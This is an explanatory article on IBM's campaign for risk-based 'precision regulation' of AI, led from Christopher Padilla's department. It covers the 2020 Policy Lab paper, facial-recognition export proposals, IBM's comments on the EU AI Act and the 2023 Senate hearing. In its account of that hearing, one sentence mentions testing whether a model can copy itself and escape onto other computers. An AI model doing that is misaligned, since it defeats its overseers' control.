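# Christopher Padilla and IBM's case for "precision regulation" of AI

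## Padilla's career and IBM's proposal of January 2020

Christopher A. Padilla is an American lobbyist and former trade official who led government and regulatory affairs at IBM, the US computing company, for 15 years from 2009. In January 2020 his department began campaigning for "precision regulation" of artificial intelligence (AI). IBM uses the term for rules that apply to specific uses of AI rather than to the technology itself, and that are stricter where the possible harm is greater. Under such rules, a bank would have heavy obligations when using AI to decide who gets a loan, but almost none when using it to sort mail.

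IBM brought the idea to most of the large debates over AI law that followed. These included debates over the European Union's AI Act, licensing (requiring developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI models), and the treatment of general-purpose models, also known as foundation models, which people can adapt to many tasks. IBM also defended open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download and run. In the United States, it argued over preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. Padilla's colleagues wrote or signed many of the documents, so his words are easy to confuse with theirs. He is also a different person from US Senator Alex Padilla and California State Senator Steve Padilla, who both work on AI.

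### From trade policy to IBM

Padilla worked in trade before he turned to technology regulation. He began in marketing, business development and government affairs at the telephone company AT&T and the equipment maker Lucent Technologies, and then directed international trade relations at Eastman Kodak. According to the International Trade Administration's *Christopher A. Padilla*, his official biography from 2008, he was an assistant US trade representative from 2002 to 2005, building support for trade agreements with Central America and Australia. He then spent a year as chief of staff to Robert Zoellick, the deputy secretary of state. The Senate confirmed him as assistant secretary of commerce for export administration in September 2006 and as under secretary for international trade in December 2007.

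Padilla's export job has some bearing on IBM's AI proposals, although other people wrote most of them. Export controls depend heavily on who will receive a product and what they will do with it, and the proposals are based on the same two factors.

Padilla started at IBM on 31 March 2009, succeeding Christopher Caine, according to Roll Call's *IBM Hires Ex-Bush Aide for Lobbying* (2009). The job involved managing lobbyists in more than 30 countries. IBM had spent $6.22 million on lobbying the year before.

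Padilla's departure from IBM is harder to date. He had left by April 2025, when Brunswick Group's *Christopher Padilla* listed him as a senior advisor at the firm, which advises companies on public affairs. That page and the Armed Services YMCA's *Christopher Padilla* (2026) both say he led IBM's government and regulatory affairs for 15 years, but neither gives the year he left. Counted from March 2009, 15 years would end in 2024. By December 2025, Mike Harney held his old title, vice president for government and regulatory affairs. The Conference Board's *Mike Harney* describes Harney as a former chief of staff at the Commerce Department. Two outdated profiles, ITIF's *Christopher Padilla* and the World Economic Forum's *Chris Padilla*, still list Padilla at IBM.

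### Where the phrase came from

IBM argued for targeted regulation before it called the idea "precision regulation". While the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act was still a proposal in Congress, Padilla wrote in a blog post that "responsible technology companies should be in the lead" as governments rethought the liability rules of the data economy, as Edwards reported in *IBM's Christopher Padilla*. In November 2018 Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, blamed "a few dominant consumer-facing platform companies" for mishandling personal data and urged governments to target them, according to Fortune's *A 'Trust Crisis'* (2018). A few weeks later, in the trade magazine i3 (2019), Rometty told the industry that "just say no" was no longer acceptable and asked lawmakers to use a scalpel instead of a sledgehammer. At Davos in January 2019, IBM described the approach as "laser-focused" in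 a blog post (2019).

The name itself seems to date from July 2019, and its first subject was not AI. IBM published a post by Ryan Hagemann, a technology policy executive in Padilla's department, which Insurance Journal's *IBM Joins Call to Trim Liability Shield for Google, Facebook* (2019) covered on 11 July. Hagemann wanted to narrow Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the US law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. Platforms would keep the shield only if they took "reasonable care" to curb illegal content. Hagemann named this approach precision regulation, meaning laws that hold companies more accountable without becoming so broad that they hinder the digital economy. The duty would fall on companies with the practical ability to remove content, and would spare firms with only a remote part in running the internet. (Liam Benham of IBM also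 used the phrase about illegal content, in an undated interview with Brunswick Group that may be slightly older.)

That post contains both main ideas of the later AI paper, which are to target the harmful conduct and to put the duty on whoever controls it. Responses to the post also raised the main suspicion about these ideas, that they serve IBM's interests. BloombergQuint's *IBM Proposes Curbing Legal Protections for Internet Companies* (2019) pointed out that the change would mostly affect social media platforms and largely spare older technology companies such as IBM. Techdirt's *IBM's Ridiculous Opportunism* (2019) went further and accused IBM of giving up Section 230 to sell content filters.

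Rometty was fairly open about whom the approach would protect. In autumn 2019, Verdict reported her saying that she had been "such a strong advocate on precision regulation" because legislators did not understand the difference between consumer data and the data businesses exchange with each other. A law written in anger at consumer platforms might stop a company from sending its own records across a border. That was a real danger for IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, and the early uses of the phrase make most sense as a response to it.

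IBM first applied the idea of precision regulation to an AI technology in November 2019, in *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*. In it, Hagemann and Christina Montgomery, the company's chief privacy officer, divided facial recognition into three kinds. Detection finds that a face is present, authentication compares a face with one stored image (as when a phone unlocks), and matching searches for a face in a database of many. They wanted different rules for each, depending on the use and the user. They opposed blanket bans but would have prohibited mass surveillance and racial profiling. Axios' *IBM calls for regulation to avoid facial recognition bans* (2019) noted that companies making this argument stood to gain from keeping the market open. Padilla dated the campaign to the same year. In a 2020 statement on exports, made after IBM had left the facial recognition business, he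 wrote of "our call last year for precision regulation", as Ventas de Seguridad's *IBM Calls for Regulation to Control Exports of Facial Recognition Technology* reported.

### The Policy Lab and its paper

The call for rules on AI as a whole came from the IBM Policy Lab. IBM had opened the lab quietly in November 2019, according to VentureBeat, and launched it formally on 22 January 2020 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. CIO Dive described it as a think tank within the company. Its two directors, Hagemann in Washington and Jean-Marc Leclerc in Brussels, both belonged to the government and regulatory affairs team, so the lab was part of the department that lobbied for IBM. Rometty hosted the launch, and the panel included the head of Siemens, a White House deputy chief of staff and the secretary-general of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Padilla contributed a statement to the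 press release, which MC Press Online carried as *Davos Panel Hosted By IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Explores Precision Regulation*. He said he saw "an abundance of technology but a shortage of actionable policy ideas".

IBM's proposal was well timed. The White House had just issued draft guidance that favoured light regulation, the European Commission was about to publish a white paper on AI, and the heads of Google and Microsoft also called for regulation that week.

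A day before the panel, IBM released *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, by Hagemann and Leclerc. It has three pages of argument and two about the lab. It starts from three principles, or "pillars". Accountability should be proportionate to the application's risk and the company's role. Transparency should cover where AI is used, how it works there and why it reaches a given result. Fairness and security should rest on tests for bias before release and during use.

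The procedure begins with a risk assessment, in which every company that supplies or runs an AI system makes a rough first estimate of the harm the system could do. The company considers the system's intended use, who will use it, how far it acts without a human, and how heavily its users will rely on it. If the company finds the system harmless, the process more or less ends there. If it finds that the system could seriously harm people's safety, rights or livelihood, as in decisions on credit or policing, the application is what policy writers call a high-risk use. Hagemann and Leclerc give no list of such uses and leave the judgement to the company.

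How strict the five duties are then depends on the answer:

1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official, who answers for internal rules and compliance.
2. Match the assessment to the risk. A high-risk use needs a detailed study, in writing, which auditors can check and which the company keeps for a minimum period. Later debates call such a study an impact assessment: a documented account of whom an AI system could harm and how, including tests for bias.
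3. Disclose the purpose of the system to consumers and businesses. Source code and trade secrets stay private.
4. Be able to explain any result with significant consequences for a person, and keep records of the training data and the input data.
5. Test for bias, robustness and security before sale or deployment and afterwards, and fix what the tests turn up.

A company's responsibilities depend on its role. The provider develops or supplies an AI system, and the deployer uses it. A company can be both. Hagemann and Leclerc call the deployer the "owner", and the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act uses "user" for much the same role. Hagemann and Leclerc do not clearly separate the two roles in one important case, because they group training a model with operating and owning it. A supplier that trains a model and then sells it would presumably count as a provider with some of an owner's duties,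 but they do not settle the point.

Hagemann and Leclerc also ask governments to do three things. The first is to have recognised standards bodies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States or CENELEC in Europe, bring interested parties together to agree on definitions, benchmarks and standards. The second is to fund testbeds, controlled settings where researchers, companies and affected communities can try out AI systems together. The third is to reward companies that adopt the standards voluntarily, possibly with a safe harbor that protects them from some legal liability. Existing discrimination law would still apply to automated decisions as it does to human ones.

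### A bank buys a credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank buys a model that scores loan applications. The supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Both begin with the rough assessment, which clearly shows a high risk. A wrong score can cost someone a home, loan officers will rely on the score, and the bank may let the software reject weak applications with no human involved.

Each company names its ethics official and then writes a detailed assessment. The two assessments would differ because the supplier knows how it built the model and the bank knows who applies for its loans. The supplier tells the bank what the model is for, and the bank tells applicants that it will use a model to help judge them, but neither has to publish the formula.

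Explaining decisions is harder. An applicant whom the bank turns down should be able to learn why in plain terms, and the bank can provide that explanation only if the supplier has sold it a model that gives reasons for its results. The supplier keeps records of the training data, and the bank keeps records of the data it enters. The bank should also have information on the model's error rates and the confidence levels of its scores.

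The supplier tests the model before the sale, and the bank tests it before switching it on and repeatedly afterward, because its applicants may differ from the people in the training data. Suppose the bank finds that the model approves 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 45% from another. Whether that counts as bias depends on the standard. One standard might compare approval rates, while another might compare how often the model turns away people who would have repaid, and the same model can pass one test and fail the other. Hagemann and Leclerc ask for remedial action "as needed" but set no threshold, which leaves whoever writes the standard to decide what counts as bias.

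The bank has more of the legal responsibility, since the paper makes owners responsible for ensuring that their use of AI systems complies with discrimination, privacy and consumer law. There is a sound argument for this, as only the bank sees the loans, but it also suits a company like IBM, which is often the supplier. The bank also depends on information that only the supplier has. The paper refers to "shared responsibility" for testing but gives the bank no explicit right to demand the supplier's results.

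### What the poll measured

IBM published the paper with a poll it had paid for. The paper reported that 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred precision regulation, and that fewer than 10% in either place wanted "broad regulation". According to Morning Consult's *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020), the firm surveyed 3,259 adults online between 8 and 13 January 2020 in the United States, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. It put the margin of error at three points for the American figures and two for the European ones.

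Those margins are far too small to explain away the result, but the wording might. Respondents chose between two approaches to technology in general, not to AI. The options were precision regulation, which "carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology", and broad regulation, which "bans the use of the entire technology".

The poll defined "broad regulation" as a total ban, which almost nobody would take the phrase to mean. People who wanted one strict law for AI in every industry, or a government permit before release, had no option to pick, and may be among the 31% of Americans and 21% of Europeans who answered that they did not know. The poll shows that few people wanted to outlaw whole technologies, which hardly any government was proposing outside facial recognition. It cannot show that the public preferred IBM's plan to the laws that legislators were likely to write.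 Neither the paper nor the press release gives the definition, so a reader of either would naturally think the figure shows more than it does.

Other answers in the same survey are better evidence. About 60% of Americans and 70% of Europeans supported regulating AI. About two-thirds of Americans and nearly three-quarters of Europeans supported regulations on risk assessment, on bias testing before deployment and on telling people when AI takes part in a decision. Most of the five duties therefore had public support, although respondents endorsed regulations on bias testing and the paper asked for something softer.

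### Padilla's reasons, and the case for suspicion

Padilla explained the campaign to Bloomberg as the paper came out. His argument, reported in *'The next frontier in tech policy'* (Brody and Carville, 2020), was mostly about timing. If the industry refuses regulation or waits, "the chances are higher that governments will react to something that happens", and the result will be "prescriptive, top-down regulation". The warning example was Facebook, where the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had secretly obtained the personal data of millions of Americans. Padilla thought AI had not yet reached that point, so there was still time to try IBM's approach. He also had a commercial reason, since complying with standards could become a selling point and might lower a company's legal liability.

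Brody and Carville saw the initiative as a search for rules stricter than the industry would write alone but milder than governments might impose. They added that IBM, after five straight quarters of shrinking sales, could benefit from the attention. Padilla had openly told them that he wanted to head off prescriptive rules. Benham was blunter in the Brunswick Group interview, saying that companies that want to avoid excessive regulation must "demonstrate that it is not necessary" and can help policymakers develop alternatives to it.

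IBM could want mild rules and still be right about which rules would work. It also had a plausible interest in rules that people would trust. In TechTarget's *IBM's Policy Lab calls for AI regulation*, Hagemann argued that without trust corporate customers would be slow to adopt AI, and Martin Sokalski of the consultancy KPMG thought the industry's calls for regulation were genuine. Still, the proposal suited IBM's commercial interests rather well. Benham mentioned that IBM had launched a service that let businesses monitor their AI for bias while it ran, and the fifth duty would have given every bank with a scoring model a reason to buy such a service.

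The suspicion has more support if the plan is judged by how much of it a government could enforce, which is a better test. The first four duties, disclosure most clearly, read as things the law should expect of companies. But Hagemann and Leclerc name no regulator or penalty and do not specify who would audit the assessments. They say explicitly that policy can encourage bias testing "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", through agreed definitions, best practices and global standards, with the safe harbor as the incentive.

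The press release issued the following day is tougher than the paper. Under its proposal for higher-risk uses, companies run the tests while government "conducts spot checks for compliance", an arrangement IBM called co-regulation. MC Press Online reproduced that sentence, but the paper has nothing like it. Spot checks would mean that an inspector could ask to see the bank's test results before anyone had complained. Without them, the bank would face only existing laws and an incentive to certify its model. In later years IBM also came to favour voluntary assessments.

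## Facial recognition exports and the draft EU AI Act, 2020 to 2022

IBM's January 2020 paper left most of its terms for others to define. Over the next two years the company had to be more specific, because two governments asked for comments on actual rules. In September 2020 Padilla presented IBM's advice on facial recognition exports to the US Commerce Department, and in 2021 IBM sent the European Commission amendments to its draft AI Act.

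### The letter of June 2020

IBM gave up part of its facial recognition business before it advised on exports of the technology. Arvind Krishna, who had succeeded Rometty as chief executive that spring, announced the decision in a letter to five Democratic members of Congress (IBM, 2020). He signed it on 8 June, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. Most of the letter concerned police misconduct and job training, but Krishna also wrote that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use facial recognition.

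The word "whether" was new. In their essay for IBM seven months earlier, Hagemann and Montgomery had assumed that police would use the technology, and had asked for regularly published reports on that use and a human check on the results. Krishna was also firmer about testing. The January paper had relied on standards and incentives, but he wrote that vendors and users share responsibility for testing AI for bias, and that the tests should be audited and reported.

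Padilla announced the decision on Twitter that day, calling it "a sunset of facial recognition products", according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. His tweet left out the words "general purpose", which later became important. ASIS International, citing Axios, also noted that IBM would continue to support existing clients. The following March, Padilla (2021) wrote to Congress in support of the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act and recalled Krishna's letter. His four reasons all concerned police accountability, such as the immunity that protects officers from lawsuits, not facial recognition.

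### Matching one face or many

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers and reports a match if that set is close enough to another. Unlocking a phone this way is one-to-one matching, and the person normally knows about the check and wants it to succeed. Searching a database is one-to-many matching, and the person may be walking through a crowd, unaware of any camera.

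False matches also increase with the size of the database. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. A stranger who picks up a phone then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking it. If the police run one photograph against 10 million faces, they should expect about 100 false matches, and any of those people could become a suspect. An operator can make the software stricter, but it will then miss more of the people it is meant to find.

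### What IBM wanted to control

In July 2020 the Commerce Department asked whether it should require export licences for facial recognition and other biometric surveillance equipment. Most of these products needed no licence for most destinations, including China, according to Mayer Brown's *BIS Considering New Export Restrictions on Facial Recognition Devices* (2020). Fingerprint and voice-print systems already needed a licence, and Hagemann and Montgomery had proposed in 2019 adding facial recognition to the same control list.

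IBM answered on 11 September. Padilla told Reuters that the government should focus on one-to-many systems, which could pick dissidents out of a crowd, and leave alone those that unlock an iPhone or let a passenger board a plane (Shepardson, 2020, *IBM says U.S. should adopt new export controls on facial recognition systems*). He made the same distinction in a blog post that DT Next covered.

IBM wanted licences for the main parts of a one-to-many system: the high-resolution cameras that collect images and the algorithms that match them against a database. It also wanted to limit certain governments' access to the large-scale computing components that such a system needs. The proposal also covered the online image databases that developers use to train the software. In the statement that Ventas de Seguridad carried, Padilla raised the concern that the people pictured may never have clearly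 agreed to this use.

IBM wanted the strictness of the controls to depend on the destination. The Commerce Department uses country groups to decide which exports need a licence, and IBM asked it to update the groups for crime-control equipment to reflect each country's recent human-rights record. The tightest limits would apply to countries with a history of abuses or of misusing the technology. IBM named no countries, although the department's notice had described China's surveillance of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

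IBM also wanted the controls to be multilateral, possibly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, as Digital Watch's *IBM advocates for US to limit facial recognition exports* noted. The arrangement's 42 member countries coordinate their export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. If the controls bound only American exporters, repressive governments could buy elsewhere. Wassenaar controls would have solved only part of the problem, because China is not a member and Chinese companies such as SenseTime and Megvii were among the leaders in facial recognition.

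### A rule about uses or about technology

In its letter to the department, IBM asked for the tightest restrictions on the end uses and end users that pose the highest risk of harm to society, according to CIO Tech Outlook's *IBM Calls For Limiting Export Of Facial Recognition Software*. This matches how IBM had always described precision regulation. The list of things to control is harder to reconcile with that approach, because cameras, algorithms and computers are technologies rather than end uses, and the same camera can watch a protest or film a football match.

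A reasonable explanation for the mixture is that American officials cannot inspect a foreign police station the way a banking regulator can visit a bank and examine how it uses a scoring model. They have to act before the goods leave the country, when they can check only the product, the buyer and the destination. Regulating by use works best where the regulator can see the use, so export control has to rely on these substitutes.

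The type of product is a rather poor basis for export controls. In its simplest form, a one-to-many search is a one-to-one comparison repeated for every face on file. A buyer with a database of faces who obtained a good one-to-one algorithm without a licence might build the restricted system themselves. The export rules would therefore have had to rely heavily on controls on buyers and countries.

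Several other companies and groups wanted to control exports only by end use and end user, rather than by lists of products. Eleven of the 22 comments that the Commerce Department received favoured this approach, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security in the Federal Register (2024). Exporters warned that lists go out of date quickly and catch harmless products, such as the facial recognition that carmakers were developing for keyless entry.

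The bureau, where Padilla had once been assistant secretary, took four years to propose a rule, which included both kinds of control. One would require a licence for any product on the control list if the buyer was a police force, prison, labour camp or similar body in a country under a US arms embargo or one the United States treated as a sponsor of terrorism. The other would add facial recognition systems made for mass surveillance and crowd scanning to the list, but exempt software that only detects faces or verifies a person's right to use a device or enter a building. Detection and authentication are the two milder categories in Hagemann and Montgomery's essay, so the proposed rule followed IBM's division closely. The exemption may not have come from IBM, since the bureau had already suggested sparing access checks when it asked for comments in 2020.

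The bureau's proposal differed from IBM's on two other points. The facial recognition controls would have been unilateral, and the rule on buyers used existing embargo lists, whereas IBM had wanted a new review of each country's human-rights record. The Commerce Department may since have withdrawn the proposal. A later department agenda, summarised by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists among the withdrawn rules one that would have changed which products need a licence for crime-control reasons. That description fits the facial recognition controls, but the summary gives no further details to identify the rule. The same agenda shows the department also dropped a plan to restructure its country groups.

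### The Home Office contract

IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition was narrower than many people thought. Within about two months of Krishna's letter, the UK Home Office had hired IBM for £7 million to work on a police data service, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*. IBM was to supply a platform for officers to search police databases, using the matching algorithm of the existing Police National Database.

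In August 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, reported that IBM would build a national biometrics platform with facial recognition for immigration officials and the police under a later, much larger contract. Wilding pointed out in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the platform would match photographs of individuals against a database. IBM had said in September 2020 that this kind of matching, known as one-to-many, was the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling and other abuses.

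The official award notice from the Home Office (2023) supports the main finding. It divides the project into five stages, starting with fingerprint searches for the police. The third stage moves the immigration collection to new fingerprint and face algorithms, the fourth adds collections such as passport records, and the fifth is "facial matching for law enforcement". The contract runs for five years, with an option to extend it by up to three more. The notice differs from the press reports on smaller points. Wilding wrote that IBM had signed "last month", but the notice gives the date as 28 June. The notice also lists a value of £65.7 million. According to Biometric Update, the government later corrected this to the £54.7 million in the press reports.

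IBM denied any conflict with its promises. Its spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, told Wilding that the company still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition and that the platform was "not used in mass surveillance". The platform would help police and immigration officers identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs, but it could not accept video, which a system normally needs to find faces in a crowd. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International rejected this kind of distinction, arguing that no use of one-to-many matching is compatible with human-rights law and that IBM should stop selling it. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused the company of stepping over the memory of George Floyd to win the contract.

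Mufti's reply is consistent with the wording of Krishna's letter, mainly because Krishna did not define "general purpose". If the term means a standard product that any customer can adapt, IBM remained free to build a custom system for any police force. Few people who read Padilla's tweet would have guessed that. Amazon's and Microsoft's promises the same week were easier to check because they applied to specific customers. Both companies stopped selling facial recognition to US police departments and told Wilding in 2023 that their restrictions still applied.

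The contract is more consistent with precision regulation than with the letter. Hagemann and Montgomery had defended police searches for suspects in 2019, and IBM's export proposal reserved its strictest limits for countries with a record of abuse. But Mufti also changed the test IBM had used in 2020, which treated systems as dangerous if they compared a face with many images rather than one. His 2023 test was whether a system can process video, so a search that compares a face with many stored photographs would count as safe.

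TechSpot reported that Krishna's original announcement had disappeared from IBM's website, apparently in early 2022. This was more than a year before the contract, and the reason is unclear.

### What IBM backed in the draft AI Act

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. IBM commented later that year in a submission that names no author, so its words can be attributed to the company but not to Padilla or Leclerc.

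The Commission's draft proposed to regulate AI in tiers, according to the danger of each use. It would ban a few practices, impose heavy duties on high-risk uses, require some transparency about others and leave the rest alone. IBM welcomed this as the approach it had long called for. It supported the bans in Article 5 and agreed that people have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system.

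One of the bans covered live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. Searches of stored photographs, like those IBM later agreed to support in Britain, would have remained legal in the EU as a high-risk use.

### What IBM wanted changed

IBM's first objection was to the definition of AI, which it thought broad enough to cover a GPS system. It suggested limiting the law to software whose outputs its developer cannot fully predict. This is hard to reconcile with precision regulation. IBM had always argued that the use determines the risk, so it should not matter how predictable the software is. Many lenders, for example, score applicants with a simple formula that gives points for income and years in a job. The developer can predict every result, but a faulty formula can still lead a lender to wrongly refuse someone a mortgage. The best defence of IBM's amendment is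 that ordinary credit and discrimination law already covers such formulas, and that opaque software needs extra rules because its faults are harder to find.

IBM was more faithful to its principle on hiring. It complained that the draft treated all human-resources software as high-risk and asked for distinctions between uses. The complaint was somewhat exaggerated, since the draft listed specific uses: recruitment, promotion, dismissal, the allocation of tasks and the monitoring of staff. Still, even within recruitment, a program that removes duplicate applications is much less dangerous than one that rejects candidates. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, made a broader version of the same criticism. He argued that the finished Act does not classify risk case by case, relies too little on evidence and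 ignores the benefits of AI, so that it regulates some areas too much and others too little. The technology industry group CCIA Europe supported his research.

IBM also asked for changes to requirements it considered impractical. The draft required data sets to be "free of errors", which no large data set is. IBM proposed instead that data be vetted "in accordance with industry standards". That would be workable, but whoever writes the standard would again decide much of what the rule requires. The draft also required human oversight that would let users "fully understand" a system's limits, and IBM replied that a developer cannot guarantee what a user will understand.

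IBM also wanted to delete the authorities' power to demand source code because it considered that power a threat to trade secrets and unnecessary for supervision. Its argument had some merit, because the bias in a trained model usually comes from the data and shows up in tests. IBM did not object to the draft's separate rule giving authorities access to the data. But code can matter when a company cheats. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it lasted.

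The table compares IBM's main requests with the Act that the EU adopted in June 2024.

| IBM's request in 2021 | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| Define AI more narrowly and exclude general-purpose tools | Covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Has no general exclusion for tools. |
| Sort hiring software by use | Keeps recruitment and staff management on the high-risk list, but exempts narrow or preparatory tasks unless the system profiles people. |
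| Vet data to industry standards instead of requiring it to be free of errors | Requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". |
| Drop the duty to let users "fully understand" a system | Requires that overseers can "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limits. |
| Let the Commission write its own technical specifications only if official standards fall short | Lets it do so only after it has asked for a standard and the result is missing or inadequate. |
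| Delete access to source code | Keeps access for high-risk systems, if authorities need it to check compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. |
| Do not count suppliers of tools and pre-trained models as providers | Makes whoever turns a system to a high-risk use its provider, but requires suppliers to help. Adds separate rules for general-purpose models. |
| Allow more than 24 months to comply | Allows 24 months for most high-risk uses (to August 2026) and 36 for AI in regulated products (to August 2027). In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. |

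IBM got at least part of what it wanted in most rows of the table. Many other companies and several governments asked for similar changes, so the table is weak evidence of IBM's own influence, but it does show that the company's practical objections were mostly sound. The clearest case is the timetable. IBM had warned that 24 months would be too short to train inspectors and finish the technical standards. The standards were late, which was a main reason the Commission proposed postponing the rules.

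### Who counts as the provider

IBM had the most at stake in its request about suppliers. The draft placed most of the duties on the provider of a high-risk system. IBM asked for a new clause stating that companies which supply software tools, components, pre-trained models or data "should not be considered providers". It was open about its interest, writing that many of its products were general-purpose tools that customers train with their own data. It gave the example of Watson Studio, a workspace for building AI models.

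For a tool like Watson Studio, the argument is strong. One customer might use it to forecast crop yields and another to score loan applicants. IBM would not know which, and could not assess the harm of a use the customer had yet to choose. The customer picks the purpose, supplies the data and sees the results, so it can best control the risk. Hagemann applied the same reasoning to internet platforms in 2019, when he wanted to put the duty on companies with the practical ability to act.

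With a pre-trained model, by contrast, the supplier has already made choices that the customer cannot see or easily undo. If a bank buys a language model and trains it further on its own loan records, the model may keep biases it learned from its original data, such as an association between certain surnames and poverty. Under IBM's clause the bank would be the provider and would have to answer for data it had never seen. Krishna had told Congress a year earlier that vendors and users share responsibility for testing AI for bias, but the clause would have left suppliers of pre-trained models with little of that responsibility in law.

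IBM accepted that suppliers should cooperate with their customers. But the draft mentioned cooperation only in Recital 60, which is part of the introductory text and not binding by itself. IBM proposed moving that recital's list of suppliers into the binding articles as a list of exemptions, without the duty to cooperate.

The clause also contrasts with IBM's advice on exports. IBM had wanted export rules to cover the components of a dangerous system, including algorithms and training images, because their suppliers make the final use possible. In Europe, it wanted to exempt component suppliers. The difference is partly justified, since European authorities can inspect a bank in Frankfurt but American authorities cannot inspect a police force in Xinjiang. It also suited IBM's business, because the company had stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition by September 2020 but was still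 selling AI tools in 2021.

The EU accepted the first half of IBM's argument but rejected the second. A bank that turns a general tool into a credit-scoring system becomes the provider of that system. The tool's supplier must agree in writing to give the bank the information and technical access it needs to comply, with an exception for some free and open-source tools. IBM's 2020 paper had not proposed giving the bank a right to the supplier's knowledge.

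## Licensing and general-purpose models, 2023 to 2024

Precision regulation assumes that someone can identify an AI system's use before the system does any harm. This is easy for a credit-scoring model, which only scores credit. But a general-purpose model, trained on a vast collection of text or images, can write a cover letter, summarise a medical record, draft computer code or help a bank judge a borrower. Its developer cannot list every use in advance, because customers keep finding new ones after release.

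IBM's 2020 procedure begins with an estimate of harm based on the system's intended use and likely users. The developer of a general-purpose model has no single answer for either. Rating the model harmless would be wrong for a bank using it, and rating it high-risk would be wrong for someone writing a birthday poem. Leaving the estimate to the deployer solves only part of the problem, because the bank knows how it will use the model but not what the model learned in training.

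In IBM's 2023 paper *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, Montgomery, Francesca Rossi and Joshua New conceded that these models can pose new risks and make old ones worse. One example was "hallucination", the production of plausible falsehoods. The three still wanted rules to depend on risk and context and to focus on deployers, while governments studied the emerging risks. IBM had a stake in how foundation models were regulated because it builds them itself. One of them, MoLFormer-XL, was trained on data about 1.1 billion molecules and predicts molecules' structure and properties. IBM partnered with the drug company Moderna to use MoLFormer models in designing medicines.

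### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate subcommittee called three witnesses to discuss rules for AI. They were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry; and Montgomery, for IBM. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). (The Senator Padilla who asks questions in it is Alex Padilla.)

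Altman proposed a new agency that would license the development and release of models above a "threshold of capabilities" and could revoke a licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold should be, Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing used to build a model, but that he would prefer to define dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects would stay below the threshold.

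In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), Montgomery compared AI to a wrench. People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an airplane, but the rules for those products depend on what they are for, not on the wrench. She therefore argued that Congress should regulate the deployment of AI in specific uses.

Montgomery asked for tougher regulation than IBM's 2020 paper had proposed. She said the law should require companies to carry out impact assessments for higher-risk uses and to attest that they had done so. She also wanted official guidance on which uses count as high-risk, a judgement that Hagemann and Leclerc had left to each company.

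One of Montgomery's proposals does not fit the wrench analogy, because it would regulate the maker of the tool whatever the customer did with it. She wanted the law to make developers disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. The proposal is sensible, and it suggests that IBM already accepted some regulation of models themselves, provided that it took the form of disclosure.

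Montgomery also opposed the six-month pause proposed in an open letter that spring, which would have halted the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. She told Senator Josh Hawley that she doubted a pause was practical and that companies should use the time to put ethics and safety first. Montgomery and Rossi (2023) made the same argument in *How to keep AI development moving without compromising safety and security*, published by the World Economic Forum that month. Altman did not want a pause either. Marcus had signed the letter, but he told Hawley that he cared more about holding back deployment until developers could show that their systems were safe.

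### What the senators asked IBM

IBM's position was less clear under questioning. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the United States needed an agency for AI, and Montgomery said she did not think so. When he asked whether companies should need a licence to produce such tools, she replied, "some of them, potentially, yes". Later Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialised, nimble agency, and she said "absolutely". Graham had interrupted her repeatedly, so these answers are limited evidence of IBM's position. Still, IBM's witness did not rule out licensing in May 2023, and within two months the company was arguing firmly against it.

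Montgomery's main argument against a new agency was that existing regulators could act at once, each in its own field, while a new body would take time to set up. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. That concession weakens her argument considerably, because an agency without powers or staff cannot act quickly.

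Senator Mazie Hirono raised the most important objection. She said someone can ask a model for a joke and then ask the same model for material to mislead voters, and she asked how a rule based on uses would distinguish the two. Her time ran out before Montgomery could answer. IBM's approach partly addresses the problem by punishing the person who spreads the false material and requiring labels on it, but these measures apply only after someone has made the request. If the aim is for the model to refuse, the duty has to fall on the developer, because nobody else can build in the refusal.

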